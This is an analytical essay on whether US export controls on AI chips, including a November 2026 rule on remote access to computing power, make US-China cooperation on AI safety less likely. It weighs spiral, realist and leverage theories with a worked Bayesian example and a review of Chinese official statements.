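# Do US chip export controls make AI cooperation with China less likely?

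## The chip controls, the AI talks and who decides in Beijing

The United States restricts China's access to the advanced chips that companies need to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), but it also seeks China's cooperation against the dangers of AI. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department filed a rule that further limited Chinese access to AI chips. President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen three days later, on the day the rule took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on American television that the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

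Critics of the controls argue that they convince Beijing of American hostility and so spoil the talks. On this view, the presidents might have agreed on more that week without the rule. Others answer that the two powers are rivals whatever Washington does, or that pressure makes Beijing willing to negotiate. One week cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody can observe the meeting that would have taken place without the rule. Much also depends on what counts as a control and what counts as cooperation, since both words cover very different things.

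### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that forbids selling a product abroad, or providing it to named buyers, without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules for AI chips and can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions. It often announces in advance which kinds of application it will normally refuse and which it will judge case by case. How strict a rule is in practice therefore depends on how the bureau handles applications. A licence permits a sale, but the buyer still has to place an order. Bessent said in November that the H200, one tier below the best chip made by the American company Nvidia, was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that few Chinese orders had come in.

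Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the use. For chips, the main product test is a performance threshold. The bureau calculates a chip's "total processing performance" by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The rules of October 2023 set the main threshold at 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips with high performance relative to their area.

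The rules depend partly on an export's destination, and the bureau sorts countries into groups for this purpose. China is in the group under an American arms embargo. The Entity List, a public register of foreign companies and organisations, covers particular buyers. A supplier may need a licence to sell a listed company even ordinary goods that unlisted companies in the same country can buy without one.

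The November rule shows that a control can depend on how chips are used. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. "Significant" means a total score above 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. The Chinese customer rents time on chips in, say, Malaysia, without ever taking possession of them.

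The chip controls would achieve little if they applied only within the United States, because most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and South Korea. The foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods made abroad. In specified cases, a foreign-made good needs an American licence if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines or software, so a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes a chip for a Chinese customer may need permission from Washington.

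Here, a tightening is a change that reduces China's lawful access to AI chips or chipmaking tools, and a loosening is one that increases it. Headlines don't always make clear which one a rule is. The November rule tightened access for Chinese companies, but it also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend towards more restriction since October 2022, though "in fits and starts".

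### Why the controls aim at computing power

To train a model, computers repeatedly adjust its parameters, the numbers that control its output, as they process text. A common estimate is that this takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take about 475 years on a single H200 chip running at 40% of its top speed, or about 17 days on ten thousand of them. The number and quality of chips therefore determine how large a model a company can train and how many experiments it can run.

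Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. That is little for one answer and a great deal for millions of users, or for AI agents that work for hours on a task. Rented chips do all this as well as owned ones, which is why Washington turned to data centres abroad. The stated purpose of the November rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by computing remotely in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

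A shortage of chips makes AI development more expensive but does not stop it. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip Nvidia had adapted for China to comply with earlier American limits. They also find that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards methods that need less computing power.

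### ZTE, Huawei and the "chokehold"

The American restrictions first targeted single companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department imposed a seven-year ban on American firms supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips, and within weeks it announced that its main business had stopped. Trump then intervened on ZTE's behalf, and in July the department lifted the ban after the company paid a $1 billion fine, placed another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

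In American law this was a penalty for one company's misconduct, but many in China drew the broader lesson that Washington could halt a large Chinese company by withholding parts. Between April and July 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, ran a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreigners. Its theme was *qia bozi*, literally "to grip by the neck", which English writers usually translate as "chokehold" or "chokepoint". The phrase soon became standard in official speeches.

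The case of Huawei, a much larger telecommunications company than ZTE, made the lesson harder to dismiss. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and Google stopped providing its Android services for new Huawei phones. In 2020 the department applied the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying the company. Huawei got no settlement like the one ZTE had paid for, and it went on to develop its own operating system and chips.

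China was already seeking technological self-reliance before these two cases. Jin and colleagues find that aim in the Five-Year Plan for 2016 to 2020. The ZTE and Huawei cases added a vivid example and a vocabulary, four years before the first broad controls on AI chips. Some evidence suggests that later restrictions had a similar effect on behaviour. Jin and colleagues also find that Chinese developers made more copies of openly available language-model software to work on around major American policy events, with an increase of 0.143 per project each week, against 0.012 for American projects. The timing fits a search for technology that no foreign government can withhold, although a comparison of dates cannot exclude other causes.

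### Four levels of cooperation

We can separate cooperation on AI into four levels, from least to most demanding: official talks, a channel for reporting incidents, a stated norm, and a verified limit on AI development or use, such as one set by treaty and checked by inspectors.

Official talks require little of a government. US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the two governments agreed to a new round at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. A first meeting followed in September, and another was due in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming on November 17.

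The second level, a channel for incidents, requires more because each government would have to tell a rival about failures at home. The two sides agreed to set one up during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the agreement for China, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the White House and the Chinese State Council. It is less clear whether the channel works. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

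A stated norm is a public commitment about conduct, with no means of checking compliance. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 would extend this norm to all major military operations, but the evidence for it is thinner and comes from Bessent. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the commitment would work in practice. It seems safest to count the nuclear norm as reached and the broader one as claimed by Washington but not yet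 confirmed by Beijing.

The fourth level is a verified limit, such as a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, checked by inspectors in data centres or by chips that report how their owners use them. The United States and China have no such agreement. It would require far greater concessions than the other three levels, since each side would give up something valuable and open its most sensitive facilities to the other.

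Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, argue that rivals can cooperate, and cite American and Soviet work to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. That work resembles the less demanding levels of cooperation, because neither side had to give up a weapon for it. Chip controls could leave talks and hotlines untouched and still put a verified limit out of reach. The record so far is only enough to test the effect on talks and hotlines.

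### Official, semi-official and unofficial dialogue

Countries talk through both officials and people outside government. In official dialogue, or Track I, officials speak for their states and can commit them. In semi-official dialogue, or Track 1.5, serving officials join outside experts in a private capacity, so they can try out ideas without committing their governments. Siddiqui and colleagues define Track II as unofficial dialogue between non-state actors from different countries, meant to build relationships and solve problems. The boundaries between the tracks are loose. For example, they count Henry Kissinger's 2023 conversation with Xi as Track II, although few private citizens have the access to discuss AI with a head of state.

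Unofficial dialogue on AI has done well during the years of chip controls. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes twelve rounds of talks since October 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The talks produced a shared glossary of AI terms. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists, issued a joint statement in Beijing in March 2024 on "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human approval.

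This is doubtful evidence about governments, since scientists can keep meeting when their governments do not. Private foundations pay for the Brookings talks, and Li concedes that the results seldom reach American policymakers. The Chinese side is less clearly unofficial, because some of the institutes involved have direct ties to ministries. Li also thought that no official framework for AI cooperation might emerge under the current administration, but the September agreement followed within months.

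### Who decides in Beijing

"Beijing" is shorthand for several bodies with different tasks. Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Communist Party, are at the top. Party commissions on foreign affairs, technology and cyberspace prepare the leaders' decisions and coordinate the ministries. A commitment on military AI or a limit on Chinese companies would have to come from this level.

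The Foreign Ministry conducts most AI diplomacy. In Geneva in 2024, the head of its North America department led a Chinese delegation that also included people from the technology and planning agencies and the party's foreign affairs office. The Commerce Ministry handles trade retaliation and runs China's own export controls, including those on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China imposed the rare earth controls in 2025 in response to American tariffs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Among the technology regulators, the Cyberspace Administration oversees data and public AI services, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes domestic industry, including chips.

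Because of this division, an angry statement from one ministry is weak evidence that the leadership has lost interest in talks. When the Commerce Ministry answers a chip rule with a restriction of its own, it is doing its ordinary job, and the diplomats who handle AI safety may carry on as before. The evidence is stronger when the top leadership cancels a meeting, or when a body with no role in trade begins to hold back from talks.

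The separation has become less clear, however. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the September meeting took place inside the trade consultations, and the Commerce Ministry's spokesman announced it. This makes it easier to practise linkage, which means making progress on AI safety depend on conduct in another field, such as chips. The negotiators seem to have tried to avoid this. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls were not part of the talks when Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials that month. But on the American side, too, one department works on both subjects. The Treasury proposed the alert system, and the Bureau of Industry and Security credits it and the National Security Council with writing the November rule, which tightened the chip controls further.

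## Turning the question into claims that can be tested

A dispute over chips could affect the AI talks, but it won't necessarily do so. The claim that controls make cooperation less likely combines several smaller claims, and people on the same side of the argument sometimes rely on different ones.

### The steps from a chip rule to a lost agreement

For a control to cost the two countries an agreement, four things have to happen:

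1. Washington imposes the control.
2. Chinese decision-makers think it likelier than before that the United States wants to hold China down, and not only to protect its own security. Their estimate of that likelihood is *perceived hostility*.
3. They become less willing to cooperate on AI.
4. The two governments fail to make an agreement that they would otherwise have made.

Any of these can happen without the next one. A control may not change how hostile Washington seems to China's leaders if they had expected the rule for months or had already made up their minds when Washington cut off Huawei. The rule may also do less damage than its text suggests. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc, did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and today's controls have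 similar gaps. Beijing might react less strongly to a control with gaps than to a tight one, or just as strongly if its leaders care more about Washington's intent than about the control's effect.

More perceived hostility may leave a government's willingness to cooperate unchanged, or even raise it, since a government that fears its rival has more reason to want a hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. CoCom's technology controls were in force from 1949 to 1994. During those years the superpowers also capped their long-range missiles and, in 1987, signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. Such controls therefore do not make a verified limit impossible, but they may still have done harm, since relations might have been better without them.

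Finally, China's reluctance can prevent an agreement only if one was otherwise possible. If the US government would never have accepted a limit on its own companies, or if nobody knew how to verify one, China's reluctance made no difference. A government that badly wanted a hotline can also become much less eager and still sign an agreement to set one up.

Controls can also obstruct cooperation without changing China's opinion of the United States. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, points out that Washington has put several leading Chinese AI organisations on its blacklists, which complicates their attendance at international conferences (Triolo (2025), in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*). Beijing may also cancel a meeting as a bargaining move, to put pressure on Washington over the control. We could distinguish bargaining from a loss of trust by what happens afterwards.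 A government that was bargaining should return to talks once it gets what it wanted, while one that has lost trust should stay away, or ask for stronger safeguards, even after Washington withdraws the control.

### How defensive steps can produce hostility

According to the spiral account, pressure reduces cooperation because each side reads the other's defensive steps as hostile and responds in kind. The American political scientist Robert Jervis set out the classic version in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). It starts from the security dilemma. With no authority above states to enforce agreements, much of what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe. They arm in response and come to regard the first state as an enemy. Jervis writes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001) that this interaction "generates strife rather than merely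 revealing" conflicts that already existed.

The 1976 book contrasts the spiral model with the deterrence model. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching memo *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) compares the two. In a spiral, a state punishes another to improve its behaviour, but the behaviour gets worse. The first state concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions, and its rival takes them for weakness and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the rival no longer believes it. Both models begin with a mistake about how the other side will respond, but they recommend opposite policies. The same disagreement appears in the chip dispute, where critics of the controls fear a spiral and many supporters fear looking weak.

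The memo also lists conditions that make concessions dangerous. One is that the rival knows its aims are larger than it admits. Another is that the concession adds to the rival's power, so that its ambitions grow with its power. Chips meet this condition because an H200 sold today can train models for years. Someone who accepts the spiral account in general may therefore still hesitate to loosen chip controls, and prefer to reassure Beijing in ways that do not add to its computing power.

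A government may fail to notice that it is provoking its rival. One psychological explanation in the memo is that officials tend to believe circumstances forced their own harsh measures on them, and assume the other side knows this. An American official who regards the chip controls as plainly defensive will then see a Chinese restriction on rare earths as unprovoked.

But a spiral does not require any such bias. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) shows this with a mathematical model of an arms race in which neither state knows the other's aims or what the other believes about its own aims. An aggressive state is more likely to build weapons than one that wants only security, so a rational observer who sees a build-up should become more afraid, even if the builder's aims are defensive.

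The same reasoning shows how a state can build trust, meaning the probability that one side gives to the other keeping its part of an agreement. It can send a costly signal, an act that reveals its intentions because a state with other intentions would be unwilling to do the same. In Kydd's model, holding back from an arms race can be such a signal. A concession without military value doesn't work, since an aggressive state would gladly make it too, while a very large one exposes the state that makes it. Kydd's later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), applies the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose one-sided troop withdrawals from Eastern Europe persuaded even suspicious observers in the West. By this standard, an American statement that the United States does not wish to contain China would do little to build trust. Selling China chips that the Pentagon would rather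 withhold would do more, provided Beijing does not attribute the decision to the chipmakers' lobbying.

Kydd himself concluded in 2005 that innocent spirals, conflicts between two states that both want only security, are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) reply in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* that this need not hold when states interact repeatedly. In their model, a peaceful move sometimes looks hostile to the other side. If both states can see that this has happened, they eventually recognise each other's good intentions and settle into peace. If the state that made the move cannot tell that it looked hostile, it mistakes the other's reaction for fresh aggression. A single error can then start a long or permanent conflict, and this risk remains substantial even when errors are very rare. The United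 States publishes its chip rules but cannot observe how Xi and his colleagues read them, which puts the two countries closer to the second case.

Some spirals involve no error. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes one type in which a state takes measures for its own security, knowing that they threaten another state. The chip controls fit this description. Beijing would be right to conclude that Washington wants it to have fewer chips, though it may be wrong about the reason.

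This is hard to check because, as Jervis points out, the same hostile act can come from the hope of gain or the fear of loss, and if behaviour alone revealed the motive, governments would notice that they were in a spiral and try to get out. Historians need to know what leaders told each other in private. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev told a closed party meeting that "short-sighted" Soviet policies had driven Turkey and Iran into the arms of the United States and Britain. That is about as strong as evidence for the spiral account gets, but Jervis still finds it incomplete because Khrushchev did not say whether Moscow would have been content with less. Nobody outside China has a comparable record of how its leaders discussed the chip controls.

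### Rivalry that reassurance cannot remove

According to the realist account, great powers compete because of their relative power, so any one export control does little to change their willingness to cooperate. Its best-known advocate is the American political scientist John Mearsheimer. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he starts from several assumptions that Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote, including that survival is the main goal of great powers, that they act rationally, and that "states can never be certain about other states' intentions". He concludes that great powers fear each other, rely on themselves and pursue as much power as possible.

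Fear is therefore central to both accounts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that Mearsheimer's "tragedy" also happens to states that would prefer peace. The two accounts differ over whether states can do anything about it. On the realist account, a costly signal can show what a government wants today, but leaders and aims change, while an advantage in power lasts. If Washington repealed every chip rule tomorrow, a realist would expect Beijing to keep developing its own chips, because the next president could bring the rules back.

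Jervis calls this possibility a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides would give up any hope of expansion in return for safety, but no arrangement can make both safe at once. His simplest example is two states that each feel secure only with the larger army. He writes that when the dilemma is deep, there are no missed opportunities for a radical improvement in relations. AI could easily produce a deep dilemma if American and Chinese leaders each believed that their country was safe only as long as it had the better models.

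Realists accept that rivals can cooperate in ways that leave the balance of power unchanged, such as official talks, a hotline or a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. The September 2026 agreement on a channel for AI incidents is therefore not evidence against realism. A verified limit on AI training would be evidence against it, particularly if China accepted the limit after a change in the export controls that had little effect on the balance of power.

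### What each side expects to happen next

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, works in the realist tradition but gives American policy more influence. In *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022), he argues that dependence on foreign goods makes a great power cautious while its leaders expect to keep buying them. Once they expect to lose access, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may decide to act before it begins. His main example is Japan, which depended on American oil and attacked the United States in 1941 after Franklin Roosevelt cut off the supply.

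Copeland applied this to chips in August 2022, two months before the first broad controls on sales to China. China then relied on Taiwan for more than 90% of its high-end chips. He advised the US to assure China that this supply would continue, even while the US withheld the machines for making such chips. He also advised it to avoid appearing to want to "keep the dependent state down". The October 2022 rules restricted both the machines and the best AI chips. Copeland conceded, however, that open trade can help a rival catch up and become a long-term threat, which is the usual argument for the controls.

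If he is right, a rule's effect depends more on what it leads Beijing to expect than on what it forbids. A severe control that Chinese leaders thought was the last might do less harm than a mild one they thought was the first of many. Permission to buy a chip would do little to improve relations if Beijing thought Washington might withdraw it within the year.

The evidence for the theory is less solid than it looks. Copeland's book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) covers forty cases of great-power conflict between 1790 and 1991 and finds support for the theory in 86.7% of those it counts. Benjamin Fordham, in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), objects that the cases are all crises, wars and the periods before them, which leaves out great powers that traded and stayed at peace, as the United States and Britain did after 1896. He adds that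 the book settles some cases in a few sentences. The theory is also about war, so applying it to a government's interest in AI talks requires a further inference. Chinese scholars do know the argument. Hu (2021), then a doctoral student at Peking University, discussed it at length in a Chinese journal under the heading of a "trade–security dilemma".

Daniel Drezner, who studies economic sanctions at Tufts University, modelled a dispute in which one state threatens another with economic harm and the target decides how much to concede (Drezner (1998), *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*). The outcome depends on how much a deadlock would harm each state and how much conflict they expect later. A target that expects many more disputes concedes less, because a concession now may strengthen its opponent or damage its own reputation in the next one. The same concern about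 future disputes makes the other state more willing to impose sanctions. The result is the paradox described in *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner (1999)), that adversaries sanction each other often but gain little, while allies rarely use sanctions but can gain a great deal from them.

One of the book's case studies covers American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula. In the 1970s, American pressure led South Korea, an ally, to give up a planned plant that could have supplied a weapons programme. North Korea, an adversary, froze its reactors in 1994, but in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors.

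The leverage account holds that controls make cooperation more likely by making the lack of an agreement worse for China. Drezner's argument is a problem for this account because the United States and China clearly expect more disputes. His argument is easier to reconcile with the realist and spiral accounts. A realist would predict his result if the expectation of conflict comes from the balance of power. If each new control adds to that expectation, his result describes one step in a spiral.

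His work fits the chip controls imperfectly, though. A sanction normally comes with a demand, and the target can end it by complying. Washington has mostly presented the chip controls as a way to deny China a capability, without listing what Beijing could do to have them lifted. Successes are also hard to count. A target that would rather concede than be sanctioned should do so before the sanctions begin, so most successful coercion should succeed at the threat stage (Drezner 2003, *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*). A list of the controls Washington imposed leaves these cases out, so a fair test of the leverage account has to include rules that Washington threatened and then dropped after China gave something in return.

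### The argument that controls feed an AI race

Triolo makes the fullest case that the chip controls in particular have damaged cooperation on AI safety. He traces the controls to two ideas popular in Washington by 2022, that governments can steer AI by controlling the hardware it needs and that the United States should use the technological "choke points" it dominates. Officials combined these with the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would gain a decisive advantage over all others.

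Triolo then describes a spiral in which the controls suggest to Beijing that Washington is racing for AGI and means to win, each side worries that the other is about to pull ahead, and neither wants to discuss slowing down. He thinks uncertainty about who is ahead could even lead one side to attack the other's data centres, or lead China to move against Taiwan, the source of the chips. He concludes that American policy has blocked an international system of AI safety rules and will continue to block it, because no such system can work without China.

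Some of this now looks less plausible. The AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 came about while the controls were still in place. Triolo's own essay also includes contrary evidence. He saw China present a new network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the first broad controls. But these forms of cooperation require little commitment, and the binding rules he had in mind still don't exist.

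It is harder to tell whether the controls or the belief in a race reduced cooperation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that competitive thinking in both countries reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". Its argument is about safety regulation and gives chips no special role. If governments hold back from cooperating because they believe in a race, that belief could explain both the chip controls and the weak agreements. Repealing the controls would then do little for cooperation unless it also weakened the belief.

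Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They advise the United States not to provoke it into a race. Their advice fits the spiral account, but their premise weakens Triolo's version of it. If China is still not racing after four years of controls, the controls have not yet had the effect he fears most. They could still have it later, especially if AI progress makes a decisive advantage seem closer.

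### A worked example

A small calculation helps to show when one more control would matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose that the United States and China have agreed to limit some dangerous kind of AI development, and that China has to decide whether to keep its part. What it gains depends on what the United States does:

| | The United States keeps the agreement | The United States breaks it |
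|---|---|---|
| **China keeps the agreement** | 4 | 0 |
| **China breaks it** | 3 | 2 |

Let *t* be China's trust, the probability it gives to the United States keeping the agreement. China's expected payoff is 4*t* if it keeps the agreement and 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*) = *t* + 2 if it breaks the agreement. Keeping it is at least as good when 4*t* ≥ *t* + 2, which means trust must be at least 2/3.

Now suppose that the United States is one of two types. A hostile one wants to hold China down and would break the agreement. A security-minded one would keep it. China's trust is then simply 1 minus its belief that the United States is hostile. Both types might restrict chips, the hostile one with a probability of 0.9 and the security-minded one with a probability of 0.6. China begins with a belief in hostility of 0.30, so its trust is 0.70 and it cooperates. Then Washington imposes a control. Bayes'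 rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new belief:

(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

In the simplest form of the spiral account, trust falls to 0.61, below the threshold, and cooperation ends. This happens even though China has made no mistake in its reasoning and the United States may well have been security-minded all along.

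If China had started with a belief in hostility of 0.90, the same control would have raised it only to 0.93, and China would not have cooperated either way. If it had started at 0.10, the belief would have risen to 0.14 and China would have kept cooperating. With these numbers, a single control ends cooperation only if the initial belief is between 0.25 and 0.33. A series of controls could end it from a lower starting belief. Starting from 0.10, the fourth control would do so, provided that each one was new evidence and did not simply follow from the earlier ones.

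The effect also depends on how likely a security-minded government would be to impose the control. If that probability were only 0.2, the belief in hostility would rise from 0.30 to 0.66. A narrow control with an obvious military purpose should therefore do less harm than a broad one that is hard to explain except by a wish to hold China back.

A hostile US government would refrain from imposing the control with a probability of 0.1 and a security-minded one with a probability of 0.4, so if Washington refrained, China's belief that it is hostile would fall from 0.30 to about 0.10. Comparing Chinese attitudes before and after a control would therefore understate its effect. That comparison would show a rise of 9 percentage points, while the gap between imposing the control and refraining from it is 29 points. The two figures differ because China already partly expected the control, so imposing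 it would change China's belief less than refraining would.

In the realist account, China gains 5 instead of 3 from breaking an agreement that the United States keeps, and the other payoffs stay the same. China can then expect 3*t* + 2 from breaking the agreement, which is more than the 4*t* it can expect from keeping it, however high its trust. It would therefore break the agreement even if it were certain that the United States would keep it. Reassurance would not change this, and a further control would do no harm because there would be no cooperation to lose. For AI, the gain from breaking an agreement may depend on beliefs about the technology. Someone who thinks that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world would put it at 5 or far higher, while someone who thinks that the winner of a race might lose control of its own AI, as Rendall and colleagues fear, would put it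 much lower.

In the leverage account, the control instead lowers China's payoff from a mutual breakdown. If that payoff fell from 2 to 1, the trust China needs in order to cooperate would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. China's trust is 0.61, so it would keep cooperating.

These results agree with the general conclusions of *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). Cooperation becomes more likely when each side expects it from the other, when neither would lose much by being exploited or gain much by exploiting the other, and when mutual cooperation is much better than mutual conflict. The example leaves out half of the problem because it treats American behaviour as given. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, which gives the example its structure, peace requires trust on both sides. Gentler chip rules would not help if Washington distrusts Beijing too much, because Washington will then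 defect and Beijing, knowing this, will defect as well, even if everyone is sure that China means no harm.

### What each account predicts

The accounts predict different observable events, but some events fit more than one account. If China agrees to talks shortly after the US tightens controls, a supporter of the leverage account will credit the pressure, and a realist will answer that talks require little of China and would have happened anyway. The talks could also fit the spiral account if they were less productive than they would have been without the tightening. Whether China accepts demanding commitments is more informative, because a realist expects it to refuse them whatever happens to the controls.

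Cases where Washington loosened controls deserve as much attention as cases where it tightened them. The spiral and leverage accounts differ just as sharply on loosening, which can also show whether damage from earlier controls is reversible. But it matters whether Washington loosened the controls freely or in exchange for something. The table includes Copeland's theory because, in that theory, China's reaction depends on what Beijing expects to happen next. A countermeasure is a restriction that China imposes in response to an American one.

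| Account | After a tightening | After a loosening | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spiral** | Perceived hostility rises. China takes countermeasures and draws back from cooperation, starting with the most demanding kinds. | Trust recovers, if the loosening was costly for Washington and looks likely to last. | Perceived hostility stays the same after major controls, or China accepts more demanding commitments after a tightening and gets nothing in return. |
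| **Realist** | Little changes. China keeps up cheap cooperation and refuses limits that would affect its relative power. | Little changes. China buys the chips and goes on developing its own. | China's willingness to accept demanding commitments rises and falls with the controls while the balance of power stays much the same. |
| **Leverage** | China becomes readier to make concessions, because the lack of an agreement now costs it more. | China has less reason to make concessions, unless the loosening was part of a bargain. | China concedes nothing after repeated threats and tightenings, or concedes more after a loosening that Washington gave for free. |
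| **Trade expectations (Copeland)** | China becomes more assertive if it expects further cuts, and stays moderate if it believes that the rest of its trade is safe. | China becomes more moderate only if it expects the access to last. | China reacts in the same way to an isolated control and to one that clearly announces more. |

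## Finding out how Beijing reads the controls

Whether Beijing sees the controls as hostile depends on what a small group of Chinese leaders believe, and they discuss American policy in secret. Outsiders have to infer their view from what people in China say and do, and the people closest to the decision are the most guarded. Xi knows what the leadership thinks but chooses his words for effect. Ministries speak for the government, usually in set phrases. Scholars at state-linked institutes may hear officials talk in private and can explain their reasoning, but censorship limits what they publish. Company founders know how much the controls hurt their own firms. The public has little first-hand knowledge of any of this, although the government may consider public opinion.

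### What Xi and Li have said

Xi made his bluntest public remark on American intentions in March 2023, five months after the first broad controls on AI chips. He told a meeting in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States were engaged in "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, as Wong, Zhai and Areddy reported in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (2023). They thought the remark unusual because Xi had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public. McDonald (2023), in *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy that poses 'unprecedented, severe challenges'*, took it to mean that Chinese leaders really think the United States is out to sabotage their country. But the accusation covered far more than chips, and Xi was explaining China's difficulties to a domestic audience, a situation in which any government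 would find it convenient to blame another country.

Three official texts on AI, all meant largely for foreigners, allow a comparison over time. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the first, the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, on October 18, 2023, a day after Washington tightened the chip rules. The other two are speeches at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, spoke there in July 2025. The fullest account of his complaint is a Bloomberg report on the South African site TechCentral. Xi spoke in July 2026, and China Daily published the speech as *Full text* (Xi, 2026).

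| | On chips | On monopolies and restrictions | On the dangers of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Initiative, October 2023** | Not named, but China opposes "disrupting the global AI supply chain" | China opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI | AI must stay under human control, and major powers should be prudent with military AI |
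| **Li, July 2025** | A shortage of chips is a major bottleneck | "Technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would make AI an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies | AI must remain a tool that people control |
| **Xi, July 2026** | Not mentioned | No mention of monopolies, but countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept", and AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" | Governments need early warning and emergency response, and measures to "forestall loss of control" |

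None of the three blames the United States by name. Xi mentioned the country once in 2026, to credit the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the idea of artificial intelligence was first proposed. The complaint became more concrete between 2023 and 2025, and then much vaguer. Even so, complaining of "overstretching" national security means rejecting the reason Washington gives for the controls. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes this as a longstanding Chinese complaint. A leader who thinks Washington stretches the idea of security doubts that security is its real motive, or at least its only one.

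Xi had several possible reasons to leave out chips and monopolies. The US and China had agreed in May to open an AI dialogue, so politeness was useful. He was also courting other countries, 29 of which had just agreed with China to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Johanna Costigan argues that such lines were not aimed at policymakers in Washington. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Beijing takes the safety of the underlying models more seriously now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, whereas decision-makers treated it as a distant concern when the models lagged.

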